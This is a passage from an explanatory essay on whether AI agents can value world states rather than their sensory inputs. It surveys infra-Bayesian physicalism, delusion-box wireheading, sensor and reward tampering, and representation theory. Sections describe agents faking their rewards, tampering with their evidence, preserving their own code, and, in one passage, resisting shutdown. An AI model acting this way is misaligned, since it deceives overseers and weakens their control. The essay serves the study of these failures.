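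Each hypothesis includes a set Φ of possible physical states, described in terms that suit the physics, such as particles or fields. There is also a set Γ of computational universes. Each member of Γ assigns an output to every program under consideration, and some of these outputs may be false. In an example from a later post on the theory, one member assigns 63 to the multiplication 7 × 9 and another assigns 42. The agent's hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, so it can include connections between them. If a calculator next door is multiplying 7 by 9, the number on its display depends on which member of Γ is true.

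An operation called the *bridge transform* uses these connections to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the agent supposes that a program outputs 0, then supposes that it outputs 1, and compares which physical worlds would be possible in each case. If the same worlds are possible in both cases, the agent has no reason to think the universe runs the program. If no world is possible in both, the agent can be certain that the universe runs it.

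In an intermediate case, a lamp will be lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share 0.2 of their probability on *lit* and 0.1 on *unlit*, a total of 0.3. If the agent has no other information about the output, the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3.

The bridge transform turns a belief about pairs (γ, φ) into a belief about triples (γ, α, φ). Here γ is a member of Γ, φ is a physical state, and α is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts. Under α, the universe runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output.

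### Caring about computations

Kosoy and Appel express an agent's values as losses, which the agent tries to keep low. The loss L(γ, α) depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. It doesn't depend directly on φ, because each hypothesis has its own Φ. A loss defined on particles, for example, would be useless in a theory of fields. The set of programs stays the same when the physics changes, and this is their answer to the ontological crises that de Blanc tried to solve by translation.

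On this theory, an agent that wants diamonds wants the universe to run a program that simulates the physics used to define diamonds and has plenty of them in it. For gliders, the program applies the rules of the Game of Life. For an agent that wants a lamp lit, the designer would still have to write down some simple physics of rooms and lamps, and the agent would have a low loss when the universe runs that physics with the lamp on.

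One consequence, which Kosoy discusses in an interview with Daniel Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, is that such an agent does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. An agent that wanted the lamp lit would be just as satisfied if a computer in the basement ran a sufficiently detailed simulation of a lit lamp. This is still a preference about the external world, because whether the computer runs the simulation is a fact about that world. But few people would accept the simulation as a substitute for the lamp.

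These agents also don't count copies of a computation. Kosoy asks whether two servers side by side are two copies of an AI, and then whether a single server is two copies if it computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She can't find a principled boundary and concludes that a universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't. In the building with two rooms, a loss based on the physics of a single room could therefore depend on whether such a room has a lit lamp, but not on whether there are two such rooms. To count both lamps, the loss would have to refer to the physics of the whole building.

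### What the agent's source code is for

The theory assumes that the agent knows its own source code, G, which takes a history of actions and inputs and returns an action. The agent uses G to work out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see something, such as a red room in Kosoy's example. It supposes first that G raises the left hand on seeing a red room, and then that G raises the right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent can therefore locate itself without a separate rule connecting its inputs to a particular camera.

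Kosoy and Appel have hypotheses describe the universe as a whole, which protects the agent from a strange kind of belief that AIXI can form. If someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, every pixel goes black. Because "all pixels black" is a very short description of an input, AIXI gives noticeable weight to programs in which the laws of physics change at that moment. In a description of the whole universe, a rule that changed physics whenever one particular camera went dark would be very complicated.

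The agent also uses G to choose. It considers each *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every history. For each policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which G follows that policy and finds the worst expected loss among them. It then adopts the policy for which this loss is lowest. G has to follow the policy on a history only if the universe has also run G on every earlier part of that history. Without this condition, the agent would also be choosing for copies that somebody had started up with false memories, so it could never trust its own memory enough to learn.

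G has a much smaller role in the agent's values. Kosoy and Appel contrast an agent that maximises its own happiness with one that maximises Alice's. The selfish agent's loss must refer to G, because it depends on what happens to whatever runs G, but the other agent's loss need not. They also describe a version of the theory for hidden states in which the world described by the agent's loss doesn't contain the agent. Its choices still matter because its beliefs connect G's outputs with the outputs of the program that simulates that world.

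### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent can be certain that the universe runs a given program but never certain that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further programs. A description in terms of tennis balls leaves out whatever the atoms are computing, and even a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out something finer. An agent that plans for the worst case must therefore allow for the possibility that any program it would hate is already running.

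Suppose a program amounts to a suffering person, and an agent's loss is 1 if the universe runs that program and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the universe runs it whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has a worst-case loss of 1, so the preference can't influence the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the loss function might as well obey what they call the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs never makes things worse.

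Death is then the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. The agent's loss also depends only on its best-off copy. A less selfish agent can still want a lamp to be dark, because it can want the universe to run a room in which the lamp is dark. But it can't mind if the universe also runs a room in which the lamp is lit.

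The principle is a problem because many preferences are for something not to happen. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* objects that the principle contradicts the intuition that creating suffering people is actively bad. The essay also argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism in general, given some reasonable extra assumptions, so physicalism isn't the only source of the problem.

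Kosoy and Appel themselves find the principle odd. They think the most plausible explanation is that perfect physicalists must obey it and that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another possibility they consider is that something is wrong with the formalism. They also suggest that an agent can never be sure death is final, so preferring death to some kinds of life might reflect a belief in an afterlife. The option they favour least is accepting the consequences.

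*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the principle, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. A new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the agent's beliefs allow. The agent can then conclude that the universe isn't running a certain program and act to keep it that way. Selfish agents can also care about copies other than the best-off one.

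This repair has its own drawback. Under the conservative transform, ruling out a possibility about computations and physics can add a new possibility about which programs the universe runs, which never happens under the original transform. In Ogren's example, there are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. A completely ignorant agent concludes that physics has no connection with which universe is true. If the agent becomes certain of universe 1, it concludes that physics does settle the matter, which it had previously ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Their concern is still unanswered, because physicalist agents lack a theory of learning, which Ogren describes as the biggest remaining gap.

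### Having the preference and acting on it

Dai's utility function can count lit lamps without referring to S, and a loss function about Alice's happiness doesn't refer to G. If the agent lost access to its source code, these functions would still rank outcomes in the same order. The agent's program matters mainly to its beliefs and choices. Selfish preferences are an exception, since an agent can't value its own program being run without some way to identify that program.

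A defender of the requirement could reply that a ranking with no influence on action isn't a preference. An agent that is certain W is true but doesn't recognise S as its own program would find nothing in W that its choice could change, because W has no channel for actions from outside. *AIXI and Existential Despair* predicts a similar problem for a physical approximation of AIXI. The machine would come to see the world as entirely physical, doubt that its decisions affected anything, and start behaving erratically.

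But people often want things they can't influence, such as good weather for a wedding, and it would be odd to say they have no preference about the weather. Even if preferences must be able to guide action, the agent needs only some connection between its outputs and the things it values. Mennen's agent has an action channel, which is enough for it to press the switch because it wants the lamp lit. Referring to its own program helps an agent act on its preferences when copies or predictors of it are around, but the agent can have those preferences without it.

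Referring to its own program isn't always enough for an agent to act well, either. In Heating Up, an agent that knew its source code could count the steps needed to crack the box. But it would also need a model of the machine it runs on, because whether those steps would overheat the machine depends on the chips and the fan.

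## Whether wanting the world differs from wanting certain inputs

An agent can act only on its history and its initial beliefs, whatever it wants. If two agents respond to every history in the same way, no experiment can distinguish them, even if one wants a lamp to be lit and the other wants a certain pattern of inputs. Heinisch's conversion of Mennen's utility function into one over histories suggests that such pairs are easy to construct. So wanting the world to be a certain way and wanting certain inputs may be two descriptions of the same thing.

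### From external states to histories

The conversion works for any world model, not just for Mennen's programs. Suppose the model gives the probability P(s | h) of each external state s after a complete history h, and the agent has a utility function U over external states. Let

V(h) = Σ(s) P(s | h) × U(s)

V gives a number to each history. *Model-based Utility Functions* uses a formula of the same form for a model's hidden states.

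Now take any policy π, and let P_π(h) be the probability that an agent following π ends up with history h. The expected value of V under that policy is

Σ(h) P_π(h) × V(h) = Σ(h) Σ(s) P_π(h) × P(s | h) × U(s) = Σ(s) P_π(s) × U(s)

The last expression is the expected value of U, so every policy scores the same under V as under U. In the lamp example, an agent that doesn't care about lamps but likes a bright picture right after pressing a switch could have the same V as an agent that wants the lamp lit.

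The derivation assumes that P(s | h) is the same for every policy. That holds if the policy affects the world only through the actions in the history. It fails in counterfactual mugging, where whether an agent that sees tails is rich depends on its policy for heads, even though the history is the same either way. P(s | h) then varies with the policy, so V would have to take the policy as a second argument.

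### What the converted function contains

Working out V for a single history requires P(s | h), which is the agent's whole world model. One has to know how often the switch fails, how a photograph affects a camera, and what a bright picture implies about the lamp in each case. A preference about the world is therefore more than a complicated preference about inputs.

Writing V down as a table isn't a practical way to avoid the model either. With two actions and two inputs, each step can go four ways, so there are 4^20, or about a trillion, histories of twenty steps. A practical way of computing V would infer the lamp's state from the history and then assign a value to that state, which requires P and U.

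This is the "second induction system" in jimrandomh's objection to utility functions over a sensory channel. AIXI already has one induction system, which predicts inputs. A utility function over inputs that didn't give the photograph the maximum score would need another, to infer facts about the lamp separately.

A reply in the online discussion of Soares's paper makes a similar point about diamonds. A commenter had suggested keeping value functions over observations and letting them vary from agent to agent. The person who replied agreed that an agent can decide only from its observations and prior beliefs. But according to the reply, a function that scored an agent for real diamonds would have to infer the state of the world from those observations, account for the agent's behavior, and then find the diamonds. That would make the function "most of an AGI" (artificial general intelligence,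 a system with broad abilities like a person's).

The equivalence still holds, and how much it matters depends on what counts as a preference. If a preference is only a disposition to act, an agent that reasons about a lamp and an agent that looks up V in an enormous table have the same preferences, and there may be no fact about whether those preferences concern the lamp. If a preference must represent its object, only the first agent can want the lamp lit, because nothing in the second agent's table stands for a lamp.

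### Chisholm's argument

Someone might still hope to define a lit lamp in terms of inputs and so do without the model. Phenomenalist philosophers tried something like this when they held that claims about physical things are really claims about the experiences people have, or would have in various conditions.

Roderick Chisholm argued against such translations in "The Problem of Empiricism" (1948). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* describes the problem as how to justify beliefs about the external world. His main target was C. I. Lewis, who replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy* with *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948).

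Chisholm's argument can be applied to the lamp. Suppose "the lamp is lit" means, in part, that an agent pointing its camera at the lamp will receive *bright*. Then the claim about the lamp entails the claim about the input. Adding a premise never destroys an entailment, so the entailment should still hold if we add that there is a cap on the lens. But the lamp can be lit while the cap is on, and then the agent will receive *dark*. So the claim about the lamp does not entail the claim about the input.

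Translating "the lamp is on" as "the agent will receive *bright* if the lens is clear" is an improvement, but "the lens is clear" is also a claim about a physical thing, so it needs a translation too. It can't mean that the picture is bright, because the lens can be clear while the lamp is off, or that the picture shows the room in detail, because a detailed picture could come from a recording fed into the cable. Any condition that rules out one sensor fault still allows others.

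An example in the New World Encyclopedia shows how the surroundings, rather than the sensors, can make an input ambiguous. White wallpaper under red light looks like red wallpaper under white light, so a viewer can't tell the paper's colour without knowing about the light.

A phenomenalist could make the weaker claim that a lit lamp makes a bright input likely. This is true in most rooms, but how likely the input is depends on how often something covers the lens. The claim therefore still depends on the condition of the sensor, now expressed as a frequency. In the formula for V, that frequency is part of P(s | h).

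Chisholm wrote about what people's statements mean, but his argument also implies a limit on what a utility function can evaluate. Without representing the conditions in which its inputs arise, an agent has no general way to infer facts about lamps from those inputs. This is an argument for a sensor model but not for a self-model, because "there is a cap on camera 2" explains the dark picture no matter who is using the camera.

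### Three agents and one lamp

An agent's utility function and model determine whether it chooses the switch or the photograph. We can compare three agents, none of which represents itself. The *input agent* wants the input *bright*. The *lamp agent* wants the lamp lit and has a sensor model. The *confused agent* also wants the lamp lit, but its model treats "the lamp is lit" and "the input is *bright*" as the same fact.

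| Agent | Value of pressing the switch | Value of covering the lens | Choice | Chance the lamp ends up lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input agent | 0.9 | 1 | cover the lens | 0 |
| Lamp agent | 0.9 | 0 | press the switch | 0.9 |
| Confused agent | 0.9 | 1 | cover the lens | 0 |

The confused agent gives the photograph a value of 1 because, in its model, anything that brightens the picture lights the lamp. The input agent gets what it wants from the photograph, but the confused agent fails to light the lamp and never finds out.

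One could object that the confused agent doesn't really want the lamp lit. Its model has a single variable for both the lamp and the photograph, and while the two match, there is little reason to say the variable represents the lamp rather than the photograph. The best reason would be that the agent gives up the photograph when it gets evidence that the two no longer match.

This agent is a small version of the one that worried Bensinger, which hacks its camera while believing it is making paperclips. Bensinger didn't know whether a deeply dualistic agent would recognise that editing its camera is an indirect way of editing its inputs. He also thought he understood the mistakes of Cartesian agents too poorly to anticipate them. He suspected that by the time someone had found the right patches, it might have been possible to build a non-Cartesian agent instead.

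That worry is reasonable for an engineer, but false beliefs are a danger to any agent. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures "much simpler than wireheading". For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Bensinger's remedy, the bridge hypotheses of *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, fits the confused agent well. The agent already links its model to its inputs with the rule that *bright* means lit, but it is certain of this rule and so can't learn that it is false.

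### Adding a warmth sensor

Suppose the agents face the same choice every day, and someone takes down the photograph and switches off the lamp each night. Each agent also has a warmth sensor next to the bulb. After an action, the sensor reads *warm* with probability 0.95 if the lamp is on and 0.05 if it is off.

The confused agent is now willing to doubt its rule and considers two hypotheses. Under the one-variable hypothesis, the picture always matches the lamp, so covering the lens lights the lamp. Under the two-variable hypothesis, the picture depends on both the lamp and the lens, so covering the lens leaves the lamp off. The first hypothesis is simpler, so suppose the agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

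The agent covers the lens, and the sensor reads *cool*. This reading had a probability of 0.05 under the one-variable hypothesis and 0.95 under the two-variable hypothesis, so the odds in favor of the one-variable hypothesis fall by a factor of 19, to about 53 to 1. The same thing happens the next day, and the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1.

Pressing the switch is worth 0.9 on both hypotheses. Covering the lens is worth 1 on the one-variable hypothesis and 0 on the other, so its expected value is the probability of the one-variable hypothesis. That probability is still 0.98 after one *cool* reading but about 0.73 after two, so the agent presses the switch on the third day.

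The input agent can reason the same way and reach the same conclusion about cameras, but it will go on covering the lens because it never cared whether the lamp was lit. The two agents behaved the same way until they made this discovery, and they respond to it differently.

A theorist could write a utility function over the inputs and actions of all three days that would reproduce the confused agent's change of mind. But it would have to include the initial odds, the sensor's error rate and the effects of the photograph, so it would be another function with a world model inside it.

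The two-variable hypothesis describes how a lamp and a lens together determine a signal. It doesn't identify the camera as the agent's own, and a guard watching the same room on a monitor in another building could learn it in the same way.

The extra sensor doesn't settle the matter permanently. If the agent could also put a hot-water bottle next to the warmth sensor, it might form a new rule that the lamp is lit whenever the picture is bright and the sensor is warm. It would need further evidence, such as the reading on the electricity meter, to find out that this rule was wrong too.

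### The delusion box

A photograph over a lens is one way for an agent to control what it sees. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a general one, which they called the delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. With every action, the agent can send it a program d, which the box applies to the real input:

input received = d(real input)

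Initially d changes nothing. Ring and Orseau then ask which of four agents modelled on AIXI will use the box once the agents have explored enough to be confident that it exists. They describe their reasoning as arguments, not proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its input. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since the box can supply the maximum reward every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore be using the box by the time p exceeds

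1 / (2 − r̄)

If it expects an average reward of 0.6 from honest work, this threshold is about 0.71.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, only once, when its inputs show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose actually reaching the goal would take eight steps, but three faked inputs would look like success. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2^(3−8), or about 3 per cent.

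The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it predicts its next input correctly. It can make the box print something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants inputs that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns little from a box whose program it wrote, so it will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

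This last agent shows that not every agent with a utility function over histories will want to tamper with its inputs. Its utility for a history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that fit h. That number depends only on actions and inputs, but calculating it requires the agent's prior over every environment, much as calculating V requires the world model.

Even an agent that wants only inputs may care strongly about the world as a means of getting them. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for the reinforcement-learning agent's program is a "simpleton" that makes the box print zeros. They argue that the best agent will then behave exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. The agent can fake its reward and still let through the real information it needs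 to avoid danger.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice about whether to replace their inputs, since those inputs might warn them of a threat. A goal-seeking agent may first try to make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for concern about the world.

### Hibbard's two examples

*Model-based Utility Functions* answers Ring and Orseau with two tiny worlds, each with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. In both, the agent can use a delusion box at any time.

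In one world, the variables change at every step by these rules, where "xor" is true if exactly one of the two things it joins is true:

new s = old r xor old v, with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

new r = old s

new v = old r

The agent sees s and v but not r. If it turns on the box, it sees two values of its own choosing instead. One of its actions is in effect a guess at r, "the environment variable that is not observed", and it gets a utility of 1 whenever the guess is right.

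The agent must therefore discover r before it can value r. During training, it finds that the pair of values it sees usually repeats in a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't keep track of a cycle that long. If the agent hides the cycle with the box for a few steps, the cycle usually resumes at the correct step, so the memory must be in the environment. Hibbard also wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidate models of the simplest suitable form, and only the true rules matched the observed cycle.

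The agent leaves the box off because an accurate view helps it guess r. While the view is clear, it can work out r from the s it saw one step earlier. With the box on, it would miss the occasional random reversals of s and guess less reliably.

In the other world, the agent sees the variable it cares about, s, and has to predict it one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, so the agent can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. With the box always on, this would fall to 0.5.

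Here an agent could easily make the confused agent's mistake and think s is its input. It can discover the difference without a second sensor by faking the input for a step or two and then stopping. The input returns to its earlier value, so something other than the input must have stored that value. In the same way, the confused agent could take down the photograph and find the picture dark again.

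Hibbard's agents protect their ability to observe the world only because they need it. He points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, and would have no reason to prefer real inputs to faked ones. Such an agent would still care about the world, just as a cook who knows exactly when the bread will be done can stop watching it and still care how it turns out.

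An agent might also replace a demanding utility function with one over its inputs that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that the agent won't do this if it judges the replacement by its present utility function, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that the environment can't read or alter. The proof holds for any utility function, so under the same conditions an agent that already prefers certain inputs would keep that preference too.

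### When the sensor is part of the world

Hibbard's agents value a variable that the box can't change. Other utility functions over external states give less protection. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows why by treating the condition of the agent's sensor as part of the external state.

In their example, a judge watches a chess game and gives a reward of 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The agent doesn't receive this reward directly. It receives

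r = d_s(judge's reward)

where d_s is the *self-delusion function* of the state s. If the sensor is working properly, d_s passes on the judge's reward unchanged. If the agent has tampered with the sensor, d_s may return 1 whatever the judge decides.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected value of r, so it tampers. A utility agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ(s) B(s | a) × u(s)

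where B(s | a) is the probability it gives to s if it takes that action. Since r doesn't appear in this formula, the agent seems to have no reason to fake it. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people whom the philosopher Robert Nozick offers an "experience machine" that supplies perfect delusions. The reinforcement-learning agent would go in, and the utility agent would not.

But d_s is part of s, so u can depend on it. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that gives each state the reward the agent would receive in it. Formally, this is a utility function over external states, but an agent that has it will fake its reward. To rule out such functions, they require u to give equal values to any two states that differ only in d_s.

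Wanting the world and wanting inputs therefore overlap. An agent that wants its sensor to read 1 wants something to be true of the physical world, because the sensor is a physical thing. If an agent represents the lamp and the lens, wanting *bright* can amount to wanting the lamp on or the lens covered. The lamp agent differs because its utility function ignores the lens. AIXI doesn't gain a preference about the world in this way, because it values the rewards its hypotheses output, not the condition of any sensor they may describe.

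Tampering can also return if the agent has to learn which utility function is correct. In another of Everitt and Hutter's chess examples, the agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose. It believes with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1, and with probability 1/3 that losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. The expected value of losing is therefore 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

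Yet the agent has a plan that seems to be worth 1. It loses on purpose and makes its sensor report a reward of 1. If it trusts that report, it will conclude that losing is good, since the other utility function would never give 1 for a loss. All its candidate utility functions are about the state of the game, but it chooses its evidence so that the one that is easier to satisfy will seem correct.

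The proposed remedy allows an action only if the agent's forecast of the reward it will receive matches what its beliefs about the correct utility function imply. By analogy, looking in the fridge may tell someone that there is milk, but deciding to look shouldn't make milk any more likely. Everitt and Hutter compare self-delusion to looking in the fridge with a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

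The rule was tested in a toy world with twenty states, some of which included a sensor that always reported the top reward of 3. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose one of those states. Under most settings, the restricted agent was permitted to choose only states with an accurate sensor. The theory so far covers a single action and a single reward, and it assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate.

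### Differences that no input reveals

A second sensor or a second look can correct an agent that confuses the lamp with its input. But some external states don't affect any input. Suppose the lamp is in a room that sends out no signal, and the agent has a button wired to the room. Program A describes a lamp that is on if the agent has pressed the button and off otherwise. Program B describes the reverse, and is three bits longer because it needs an extra instruction. Both programs print the same inputs whatever the agent does.

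The three bits give A a prior weight 2³ = 8 times that of B. Each new input multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs gave it. Here the ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 8 to 1.

If A and B were the only candidates, pressing the button would light the lamp with probability 8/9 and leaving it alone would do so with probability 1/9, so Mennen's agent would press it. Some shorter programs also print the same inputs but leave out the lamp. Mennen's utility function can assign these programs a utility of 0 whatever the agent does, so they reduce the value of both actions without changing the choice.

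Hibbard's agent would do worse, because it keeps only the most probable model. That model would probably leave out the lamp, so the agent would find nothing in it that matches its specification. The hidden variable r in Hibbard's own example differs from the lamp because it affects what the agent sees later.

The equivalence between U and V still holds in the sealed room, but V gives an odd description of what the agent wants. The inputs are the same whichever action it takes, so V depends only on whether it presses the button. This makes Mennen's agent look like a version of Twitch-bot that likes pressing buttons. But if someone opened the room and the agent found that pressing turns the lamp off, it would stop pressing, whereas Twitch-bot would carry on.

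The agent can want the lamp lit and act accordingly, but what it does in the sealed room depends on which programming language its designer chose. A program's length varies with the language, so in another language B might be shorter than A, and the agent would then leave the button alone. For most questions, enough evidence can outweigh a difference like this, but no evidence bears on the sealed lamp.

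The preference is still meaningful. People can hope that a friend who died alone wasn't in pain, even if they know they will never find out. But the preference can only be as good a guide to action as the prior it relies on.

### Models made of predictions

Some world models can't represent the sealed lamp. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh describe a system's state by predicting what an agent would observe if it took various sequences of actions, which requires no variables for hidden causes.

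Suppose the agent can wait, take down any photograph, or switch off the lamp in front of the camera, and that each action works perfectly. The following predictions give the probability that the next input will be *bright*.

| Situation | If it waits | If it takes down any photograph | If it switches the lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, lens clear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp off, lens clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
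| Lamp on, lens covered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp off, lens covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each situation has its own row of predictions, so the agent can distinguish all four without a variable for the lamp or the lens. A designer could give it a utility function equal to the prediction about taking down the photograph. In this room, that prediction is 1 exactly when the lamp is on. The agent would therefore press the switch and not cover the lens, even though its model covers only actions and inputs.

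This is a modern relative of phenomenalism, and Chisholm's argument applies to it too. If there were a second photograph under the first, the agent could take down the first and still receive *bright* with the lamp off. The designer could add a prediction about taking down both, but would also have to add one for every other way the input could fail to match the lamp's state.

The method loses no predictive power compared with a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a standard kind of model that has hidden states and moves between them with certain probabilities. *Predictive Representations of State* shows that any system has a predictive representation that needs no more predictions than the smallest POMDP for that system has states.

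For the sealed room, programs A and B give the same predictions for every sequence of actions, so in this representation they are the same model. An agent that used it could want the button pressed but not the sealed lamp lit. The smallest POMDP would also leave out the lamp, since including it wouldn't improve any predictions. Adding a self-model wouldn't change this, because an agent that knew every detail of its own hardware would still have no variable for the sealed lamp.

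## What ties a learned state to something outside

A model made of predictions cannot represent the sealed lamp. But an agent that learns only from inputs can still represent more than inputs, just as astronomers with only telescope readings have theories about stars. Unlike the astronomers, a learning agent has nobody to tell it what its internal states stand for. One of these states may switch on whenever the lamp is lit and the lens is clear, and something has to make it represent the lamp rather than the picture of the lamp.

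### The distality problem

Suppose an agent has an internal state R that switches on when its camera sends a bright picture. A lit lamp gives off light, the light forms an image on the camera's sensor, and the sensor sends a signal that switches R on. R varies with every link in this chain. Philosophers call the question of which link R represents the *distality problem*, because the lamp is distal (at the far end of the chain) and the signal is proximal (at the near end). In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and not light waves or retinal images, and argues that even the most sophisticated theories based on a state's causes have trouble explaining this fact.

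If R represented whatever it correlates with best, it would represent the signal rather than the lamp. Suppose the lamp is on half the time and, independently, a bright photograph covers the lens on one day in ten. The picture is then bright with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A lit lamp always goes with a bright picture, so when R is on, the lamp is on with probability 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, while the signal is bright with probability 1. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories based on information alone put what a state represents at the wrong point in the causal chain.

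Such theories also struggle to explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her belief represented whatever causes it, she would believe that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. Likewise, R could never be wrong about the lamp, because any photograph that switched R on would become part of what R represents.

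### Dretske and Millikan on what a state is for

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given normal background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. Because a state can't indicate something false, indication alone doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Dretske proposed that R represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured them for doing so, and a diseased heart keeps this function even if it no longer pumps. Similarly, a state can sometimes fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. Learning, like evolution, can give a state its function.

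That makes room for error but leaves the distality problem, because R might have the function of indicating the signal rather than the lamp. In 1986 Dretske suggested that an animal's ability to learn solves this problem. An agent that first detects the lamp by camera might learn that warmth near the bulb, or a hum from its transformer, also goes with a lit lamp. Any of these signals can then switch R on without the others, and they have the lamp in common. R can't have the function of indicating a fixed list of signals, such as "bright or warm or humming", because the list changes whenever the agent learns another way to detect the lamp.

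The main difficulty is that the list is finite at any given moment, so a critic can say that R's function changes as the list grows. Dretske's proposal also seems to deny distal content to animals that have fixed ways of detecting things, although Burge credits these animals with perceiving objects. Schulte proposes instead that a perceptual state has distal content if it comes from a constancy mechanism and meets two further conditions. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of this proposal is a restricted version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction.

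Ruth Millikan looked instead at what an organism does with a state. She distinguished the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, the animal or mechanism that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the hearer survive. Running up a tree helps if there is a leopard nearby, but not if the caller merely has a leopard-shaped image on its retina. So the call is about leopards rather than retinal images, because leopards explain why the response is useful.

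Often, several descriptions of what a state represents explain its usefulness equally well. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and this helped its ancestors because those things were usually flies, which are food. The frog's state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark thing. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that Millikan's framework narrows the choice but doesn't completely solve the problem.

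Neither theory requires the agent to represent itself. The theorist refers to the agent's history, and in Millikan's theory also to its needs, but the agent doesn't have to. A monkey, for example, can respond to a leopard call without thinking that the leopard might eat *it*.

Millikan similarly takes the content of a desire to be the result it has the function of bringing about. If training counts as a kind of selection, an agent could come to want a lamp lit because its training favoured lighting lamps. But if every bright picture during training came from a lit lamp, the lamp and the picture explain the agent's success equally well. Its training then gives it no reason to prefer switching on the lamp to looking at a photograph of a lit one.

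### A network that learned only moves

Computer scientists can look inside a trained network for states of this kind. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with a small version of GPT, a type of language model, which they trained to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello. Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4" and "H6", not the board or the rules.

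The larger of their two training sets contained 20 million games of random legal moves. After training on it, the network made an illegal top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy on a set that left out every game beginning with that move. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

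Li and colleagues then used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Because a probe can pick up information that a network never uses, they also altered the network's activity until the probe classified a disc as the other colour. If the network was using its record of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

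In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

These networks learned from moves and came to represent something other than moves, so learning from inputs alone doesn't rule this out. But the moves and the rules together determine every disc on the board. A lamp is different, because the same pictures can fit a lit lamp and an unlit one. The Othello result shows that a network can summarise its history in terms of hidden structure, but leaves open whether it would represent a state that its history doesn't settle. The result also doesn't show that the network has any preference. Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves,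 not to win, and a record of the board can improve predictions without making the network favour any position.

### "Mine" and "yours"

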